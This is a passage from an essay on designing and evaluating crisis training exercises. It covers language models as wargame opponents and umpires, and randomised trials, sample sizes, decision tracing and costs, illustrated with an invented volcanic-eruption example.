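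Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models made the last move of a crisis in which only their side had nuclear weapons. When only the language of the prompt changed, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. An organiser who rewrites a paragraph of the prompt could therefore change how a model playing the enemy behaves, perhaps without realising it.

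Few researchers have compared newer models with people in an actual training exercise. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that groups of MBA students received in four simulations, three of which had two rounds.

| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
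| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Each list had three to six actions, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students about that often. The models may still have played realistically, because a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, and the students had never run a government. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about how to beat an opponent, which is very different from what Payne found.

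Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix game as an expert does. They have no grudges, they remember too much, and they may treat winning as completing a task when a person would think about survival. Designers can make the models imitate some human traits. Payne, for instance, made old events fade from the models' memory while major betrayals stayed vivid. Cohen would presumably reply that nobody knows exactly what people forget in a crisis, so the designer is guessing.

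### AI opponents and umpires in training

In September 2026 the U.S. Naval War College (2026) held its first conference on AI in analytical wargaming, and two of its students have built an AI tool that suggests possible moves and countermoves to commanders. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports on plans for Marines and others to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups, then review their play with help from a language model. AI opponents are easier to justify in such battles than in diplomacy, because engineers can measure a drone's speed and range, whereas diplomacy depends partly on traits nobody can measure, such as a foreign minister's pride.

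Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that AI-generated opponents would give young officers more realistic practice and make them more confident, creative and adaptable. They want doctrine, trained instructors and continuing evaluation to accompany the use of these opponents. The evaluation should measure skill as well as confidence.

Language models can also help without playing the enemy. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a platform where models can advise human players, write injects in response to players' decisions and evaluate the results. Panda and Reddie favour supporting roles like these, including checking a scenario for contradictions and searching a game's notes for moments when players' reasons did not match their actions.

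Umpiring is riskier, because the umpire decides which lessons the players learn. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies wargamers' methods of adjudication to AI judges, cites research showing that language models are not fair evaluators, since changing the order of two answers could change the verdict. In a matrix game, the organiser could give the arguments to several models in different orders and treat any disagreement as a sign that the odds are uncertain. A human umpire should still make the ruling and explain it.

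Language models are attractive for training mainly because they make repetition easy. In the eruption exercise, the prime minister's team bargains with the exporter once, in front of colleagues. With a language model playing the exporter, each official could bargain twenty times in a week, and trainers could give the model a different hidden goal each time. Officials could practise asking what the other side needs and see what happens when they delay.

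Repetition can also reinforce a mistaken lesson. Suppose the real exporter would release the grain in half of such negotiations, but the model does so in only one in ten. After twenty rounds, an official will have seen about two successes and may reasonably conclude that bargaining is a waste of time. More rounds would make the official surer of this mistake, which is the danger of Hogarth's wicked environments.

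Using several models with differently worded instructions would show how much of the exporter's behaviour comes from the software. For now, it is safest to have officials practise with models beforehand and have people who know the neighbouring government play it on the day. In the debrief, these players could tell the officials which habits from practice would have failed with the real ministry.

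## How can one measure whether an exercise changed decisions?

Suppose the agriculture minister orders a bigger grain reserve a month after attending the eruption exercise. The effect of the exercise is the difference between this order and what the minister would have done without the exercise. Nobody can observe that alternative, so an evaluator has to estimate it, usually from similar people who did not attend.

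### What surveys and before-and-after tests miss

Most organisers hand out a feedback form, but the answers are very weak evidence about later decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) pooled 34 studies that had measured the same training in more than one way. How much trainees liked a course was almost unrelated to how much they learned (a correlation of 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match) or to how they later performed at work (0.07). How useful they expected the course to be in their job was more strongly related to later performance (0.18) than their enjoyment or their score on a knowledge test (0.11). Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees who judge usefulness also consider the obstacles they will face at work. The 0.18 comes from only three studies and is still a weak correlation, but an organiser with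 room for one question would do better to ask about usefulness than enjoyment.

People also misjudge their own learning. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, physics students randomly assigned to active classes learned more than those assigned to lectures, but felt they had learned less. They seem to have taken the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. For the same reason, a demanding exercise might get worse ratings than a polished talk.

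People may also report better decision-making after training that did not cover the decisions in question. Hylander, Gyllencreutz and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulance Commanders' Reluctance to Enter Road Tunnels in Simulated Incidents*, randomly assigned 20 Swedish ambulance staff to an online course about accidents in road tunnels or to a recorded lecture that did not mention tunnels. Six months later, four of the six people from the lecture group who filled in a form said their decision-making in tunnel accidents had improved, compared with two of five from the course group. Tests found no difference between the groups.

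Testing people before and after the exercise is closer to what an organiser needs, but anything else that changed in between could also explain the difference. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* notes that people may do better the second time because they have got used to the task. In *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation*, 78 health professionals, administrators and community workers in India took a programme of lectures, walkthroughs and tabletop play with miniature figures. All three groups scored much higher afterwards. The figures may have helped, but the lectures alone might have raised scores as much. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, one of the Cambridge centres behind the AI race game of that name, says the game is evaluated through surveys before and after play, observation and the facilitator's assessment. These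 methods have the same weakness unless similar people who did not play also fill in the surveys.

Comparing people only before and after an intervention can greatly overstate its effect. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* reviews psychological debriefing for workers who have been through a trauma, which is a different practice from the debrief after an exercise. In before-and-after studies, symptoms fell by an average of 1.78 standard deviations. In randomised trials, the benefit was 0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Many people recover from a shock in time, and the before-and-after figure included this recovery.

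Readers often cannot check for such problems. Of the 15 articles reviewed in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Trainers usually organise an evaluation around a model that Don Kirkpatrick developed in the 1950s while teaching industrial supervisors. According to Kirkpatrick Partners' *The Problem Nobody Talks About*, the American Society for Training and Development asked him in 1959 for an article on his evaluation work, and he proposed four articles, on reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Other people later called these levels and drew them as a triangle.

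| Level | Question | Possible evidence from the eruption exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did people find it valuable? | Players rate the day 4.6 out of 5 |
| Learning | Did they learn what they needed? | Players know what the law on slaughter allows |
| Behaviour | Do they act differently at work? | An official asks the exporter about its stores before drafting a plan |
| Results | Did it make a difference? | The country can divert animal feed within a week |

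The model is useful mainly as a reminder to measure behaviour and results, the last two rows. American survey data from the mid-1990s, which Alliger and colleagues cite, showed that companies measured reactions in over 90 per cent of courses, learning in about a third, behaviour in about a tenth and results in almost none. Evaluators of exercises still use the model. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a tabletop competition for 90 nurses from 30 Chinese health institutions.

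Critics of Kirkpatrick's model object to what people infer from it. In 1989 Alliger and Janak identified three doubtful assumptions, that each level is more informative than the one below, that each causes the next, and that all the levels are positively correlated. According to *Performance Evaluation*, Elwood Holton went further in 1996 and called the model a mere taxonomy with no causal relationships between its levels. Kirkpatrick replied that readers could call it a taxonomy if they preferred, but that it did show how the levels were related. *Assessing Training Outcomes From Levels to Learning Ecosystems* (Egan, Kim and Ghosh, 2025) returns to Holton's critique.

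The weak correlations support Kirkpatrick's critics. *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, a meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, found average benefits of about 0.6 standard deviations at all four of Kirkpatrick's levels. These averages do little to support his model, because far more studies measured learning than results, so the averages do not follow the same trainees from one level to the next. The effect shrinks substantially when researchers compare learning with later behaviour at work, according to Grossman (2011).

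The model has two further gaps for staff who govern catastrophic risks. Under the model, an official who leaves the exercise with a new belief about volcanoes has learned something, even if the belief is wrong. The levels also specify what to measure but not what to compare it with, so a change in behaviour at level three might have happened without the exercise.

### Designs that provide a comparison

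The organiser can randomly assign half of the staff to the exercise and the other half to a briefing that lasts as long and covers the same facts. The two groups should then differ only by chance in ability, interest in the subject and everything else before the exercise, so a large difference in their later decisions is probably due to the exercise. If the second group stayed at their desks instead, the difference could also be due to the first group having spent a day thinking about the subject.

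One senior institution has run such a lottery, although such institutions often say they cannot. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) studied about 200 people entering an elite branch of Pakistan's government, whom it calls deputy ministers. The academy that trains them normally forbids experimenters from assigning them at random, but its rule covered only on-site training, and the pandemic had moved the course online. A lottery gave each official either a textbook on telling cause from correlation or a self-help book. Both groups wrote essays about their book, competed for prizes, watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed how to use the book at work.

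About six months after receiving the books, the officials chose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building computer labs in schools, a choice that officials of similar rank faced at the time. They then read the results of a long randomised study in which deworming had raised later earnings, and chose again. Among those with the textbook, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The other group showed no such shift. The researchers had recommended the computer labs, to make sure that officials who switched to deworming were not just trying to please them. The officials who switched were those who had previously underestimated the benefit of deworming, as one would expect if they were responding to the evidence.

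This is much better evidence of a changed decision than any study of exercises for catastrophic-risk staff provides. However, the officials were making choices in a survey, not spending money. The course had also taught them to trust randomised studies, the kind they then read, and there are no such studies of volcanic winters or AI emergencies.

Managers who dislike leaving anyone out can use a waiting list. Half of the staff, chosen by lottery, play in March, the rest play in November, and everyone takes a test in September. The lottery is essential, because the French students in the racing-case experiment chose their own dates, which left some doubt about the result. Waiting can also affect people. In trials of therapy for depression, patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and patients who got their usual care by 0.64, according to *The overestimation of the effect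 sizes of psychotherapies for depression*. The gap was no longer statistically significant after a correction for unpublished trials. If the gap is real, a treatment will look more effective when compared with a waiting list than with ordinary care. Officials who know they will be trained in November might similarly put off reading about volcanoes until then.

If only half of an office does an exercise, the other half will learn some of it from their colleagues. Assigning whole offices to do the exercise or not avoids most of this spillover and suits a method that people use in groups anyway, but it requires many more participants.

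If everyone must play, the organiser can still randomise the scenario, as Phadnis and colleagues did with transport experts. Half the groups might face an eruption that ruins the harvest, and the other half one that turns out to be harmless. Each group would then divide the same emergency budget. If the first half put far more money into food, the designers' choice of ending has influenced their spending. This design can reveal whether players treat an invented story as evidence, but not whether the exercise was better than a briefing.

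### How many people a trial needs

A trial that is too small will usually miss a real effect. Hylander and colleagues planned for 10 people per group because they expected nearly everyone who took the tunnel course, and almost no one who didn't, to know how to enter a tunnel safely. A month later, none of the 20 participants chose the right answer on how to do so. Across all 15 questions, the results were compatible with anything from the course lowering scores by almost two correct answers to raising them by 0.7. The trial therefore ruled out the large benefit its designers had expected, but not a modest one.

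For a training exercise, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations is a reasonable target. It lies between the 0.29 that Wouters and colleagues found for learning games and the 0.6 for workplace training in general, and it would put the average player ahead of about 66 per cent of the people who had the briefing. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it does not. These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

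people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4² = 98

An arm is one side of the comparison, so the trial needs about 196 people if each of them is assigned separately.

Groups need more, because people who spend a day together influence one another. If one persuasive player convinces a table of twelve that waiting is always wrong, the evaluator has twelve similar answers but not twelve independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the number by which to multiply the sample, called the design effect:

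design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1

The trial now needs 98 × 2.1, or about 206 people per arm. This is 17.2 groups of twelve, so the organiser needs 18 groups per arm, or 432 people altogether.

The correlation of 0.1 is a fairly cautious guess. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching at a clinical site or on a programme. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care* used 0.037, from a study of Italian public servants, but players who have argued with each other all day may well be more alike than people who only share an employer. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

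| Effect (standard deviations) | Correlation within groups | Groups of 12 needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 69 |

Making the groups bigger helps little. With 24 people in each group, the trial would still need 14 groups per arm, which raises the total from 432 people to 672. Testing people before the training helps more, because the evaluator can then adjust for how good each person already was. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.7, a trial that assigns people individually needs only about half as many people. Few ministries have hundreds of suitable staff, so most would have to pool results with other ministries or over several years, using the same test each time.

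### What to score

An in-tray task is a good substitute for a real decision. The participant gets a dozen emails and reports about a developing problem and has an hour to write instructions, giving a reason for each. In a budget task, the participant divides a fixed sum among competing programmes. Senior officials will do such tasks. In *The Policy Preferences of Deputy Ministers* (Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 high-level Pakistani officials divided money between their two main policy priorities while the researchers varied the cost of moving money from one to the other.

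At least two experts should score the answers without knowing who had which training, using criteria written before the exercise. The criteria should not just reward agreement with the exercise's message. An organiser who has spent a day warning about delay will be tempted to give points for speed, and trained staff would then score well even if they had become reckless. The most serious objection to measuring changed decisions is that a changed decision may be a worse one. Organisers can partly address this by giving everybody two cases that look alike at first, one where the evidence justifies acting at once and one where it justifies waiting. Staff who have learned to judge evidence will do better on both, while staff who have only become alarmed will do better on the first and worse on the second.

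Evaluators can check whether an official's probability estimates are coherent without knowing the true probabilities. If an official puts the chance of a major eruption at 2 per cent a year, the chance over ten years should be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). An answer of 5 per cent would be inconsistent with the annual estimate. The chance of an eruption that causes a famine also cannot exceed the chance of an eruption. Coherent estimates can still be badly wrong, so evaluators should also collect forecasts of related events a few months away and mark them with the Brier score.

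Catastrophes are too rare to show whether an exercise made officials' estimates of the risk more accurate. Suppose one official puts the annual risk at 1 per cent and another at 2 per cent. Over 1,000 years, they would expect 10 and 20 events respectively. Sixteen or more events would occur about 5 per cent of the time if the first official were right and about 84 per cent of the time if the second were, so it would take a record of roughly that length to tell them apart with the usual confidence. Observing 50 countries for 20 years is equivalent to 1,000 years of data only if the events in each country are independent, which they would not be if an eruption dimmed the sun everywhere.

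The main test should come some months after the exercise, when the excitement has faded. The racing-case study, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019, accepted manuscript), compared students who had trained up to 11 days before the case with others who had trained 43 to 52 days before. The worse choice was made by 57 per cent of the first group and 63 per cent of the second, a difference that could be due to chance. However, studies with long delays tend to lose participants, and five of Hylander's 20 had no usable results at six months. If the people who drop out of the exercise group are mainly those it bored, the remaining results will make the exercise look more effective than it was.

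### Tracing decisions through an institution

Staff may give better answers on a test after an exercise without changing their budget decisions. To find out whether the institution acted differently, the evaluator needs to know what it already planned to do, and the best time to ask is before the exercise. Each unit can keep a decision log that records the relevant decisions it expects to make in the next year, what it currently intends, how sure it is and what might change its mind. Without such a log, officials can easily present an old plan as a result of the exercise.

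After the exercise, an evaluator checks whether each recommendation has led to changes in budgets, plans and laws. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that exercises are effective only if organisations carry out the resulting recommendations. The evaluator should record money spent and powers tested, because a recommendation can be described as "accepted" or "taken forward" before anyone has started on it.

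Tracking a recommendation shows that a change came after the exercise, but not what caused it. To find the cause, political scientists use process tracing, in which they work out what evidence each possible explanation would have left and then look for it. If the exercise caused a new law, the first instruction to draft it must date from after the exercise. An earlier draft would rule out the exercise as the law's origin. A minute in which the minister quotes the exercise report as the reason for the law would be strong evidence that the exercise caused it, because such a minute would probably not exist otherwise. There is evidence of this kind for the bill that followed Exercise Cygnus.

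An evaluator can also work backwards from a real emergency, as *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* does from a terrorist attack with mass casualties. Staff then describe which parts of their response they had practised. They tend to remember the exercises that resembled the attack and forget the rest, so records from before the event are more reliable than interviews.

Comparing bodies that held an exercise with similar bodies that did not helps to separate the effect of the exercise from that of events that affect everyone. If regions that held an exercise went from completing 30 to 55 per cent of their planned preparations, and other regions went from 32 to 45 per cent, the exercise may account for 12 percentage points (25 − 13). This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which is doubtful if the keener regions volunteered first. Deciding the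 order by lottery makes the assumption much safer.

Institutions rarely make major decisions about catastrophes. A cabinet, for example, may face only one decision about volcanic winter in a decade. Evaluators therefore have to count smaller preparatory decisions, such as who is on the night duty list. These are less important and are also the easiest for organisations to change.

Even when records are secret, an auditor with security clearance can hold the logs, score them and publish only the totals. Measuring a country's preparedness when no disaster has occurred is harder, but an evaluator can test it by telephoning the duty officer at two in the morning and timing how long it takes to find someone who can release the grain reserve.

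### One evaluation from start to finish

The fictional country with the eruption exercise has 36 regional emergency offices, and each can spare twelve people. All the numbers that follow are invented.

In January, every office files a decision log with the national auditor, and all 432 staff take an in-tray test about a flood. A lottery then picks 18 offices to play the eruption exercise in March. The other 18 have a one-day briefing with the same facts about harvests, laws and trade, and will play the following year. In September, everyone takes a second in-tray test about poisoned drinking water, which neither the exercise nor the briefing covered. It has two cases, a real emergency and a false alarm. Retired officials from abroad score the answers without knowing which office each one came from.

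| | Exercise | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the day "excellent" | 85% | 60% |
| Average test score in January | 45 | 45 |
| Average test score in September | 56 | 50 |
| Acted in time in the real emergency | 66% | 50% |
| Overreacted to the false alarm | 24% | 25% |

The six-point advantage in September is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, since individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Allowing for the groups, the true advantage is probably between about 2 and 10 points. An evaluator who had tested only the players would have reported a gain of 11 points, nearly twice the six-point advantage. The players did not overreact more often, so the exercise seems to have improved their judgement and not just their willingness to act.

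The evidence about the offices is weaker. In the January logs, six offices in each half already intended to find out who could order farmers to hand over animal feed. A year later, 13 of the 18 exercise offices and nine of the 18 briefing offices have done so. The difference is encouraging, but chance could easily produce it. Although the trial is large enough to detect a change in people, it has too few offices to detect a moderate change at that level.

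Players in several regions also noticed the gap in the law on slaughtering livestock. There is only one national law, so a lottery cannot show whether the exercise changed it, and the auditor turns to the documents. The agriculture ministry's log from January does not mention changing the law. A minute from April cites the exercise and includes a request for a lawyer to draft a new power. In June an outbreak of cattle disease abroad gets ministers interested in livestock, but the lawyer has already been at work for two months, so the outbreak cannot have prompted the drafting. The auditor also asks the ministry's legal team for any earlier drafts and finds none. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the exercise prompted the law, and could separately ask lawyers who had no part in the exercise whether the law is a good one.

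### What an improved decision costs

*The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises* says that exercises are "not cost free", but published costs are scarce, so these figures are also invented. A day of twelve people's time costs $6,000 for either the exercise or the briefing. Preparing and running the exercise costs another $4,800 per office, compared with $1,200 for the briefing. The trial measured the advantage of the exercise over the briefing, so the relevant cost is the difference, $3,600 per office.

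In the test, 16 more people in every hundred acted in time. The calculation also depends on how many relevant decisions each person makes before the effect wears off and how much of the improvement carries over to real work, neither of which the trial measured. Grossman repeats a 1982 estimate that only 10 per cent of spending on training carries over to the job. That estimate is old and does not concern decisions, but it gives a figure for the unfavourable case.

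| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant decisions per person | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the improvement that carries over | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Improved decisions per office | 3.84 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Extra cost per improved decision | $940 | $3,750 | $18,750 |

In the middle case, 12 people × 2 decisions × 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.96 improved decisions, at a cost of $3,600 ÷ 0.96 = $3,750 each. The three estimates differ by a factor of 20 although they all use the same trial result. If the true advantage were at the bottom of its range, about 2 points on the test, only about 5 more people in a hundred would act in time, instead of 16, and the middle estimate would rise to about $12,000. If managers also overruled four out of five of the improved decisions, it would rise to about $60,000.

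Even $60,000 would be worth paying for a better decision about two million tonnes of grain, but it would be far too much for a better telephone list. The ministry should therefore record which decisions improved as well as how many. It could also narrow the range by having the auditor score a random sample of real decisions from both sets of offices, because the share that carries over to real decisions is the assumption with the least evidence.
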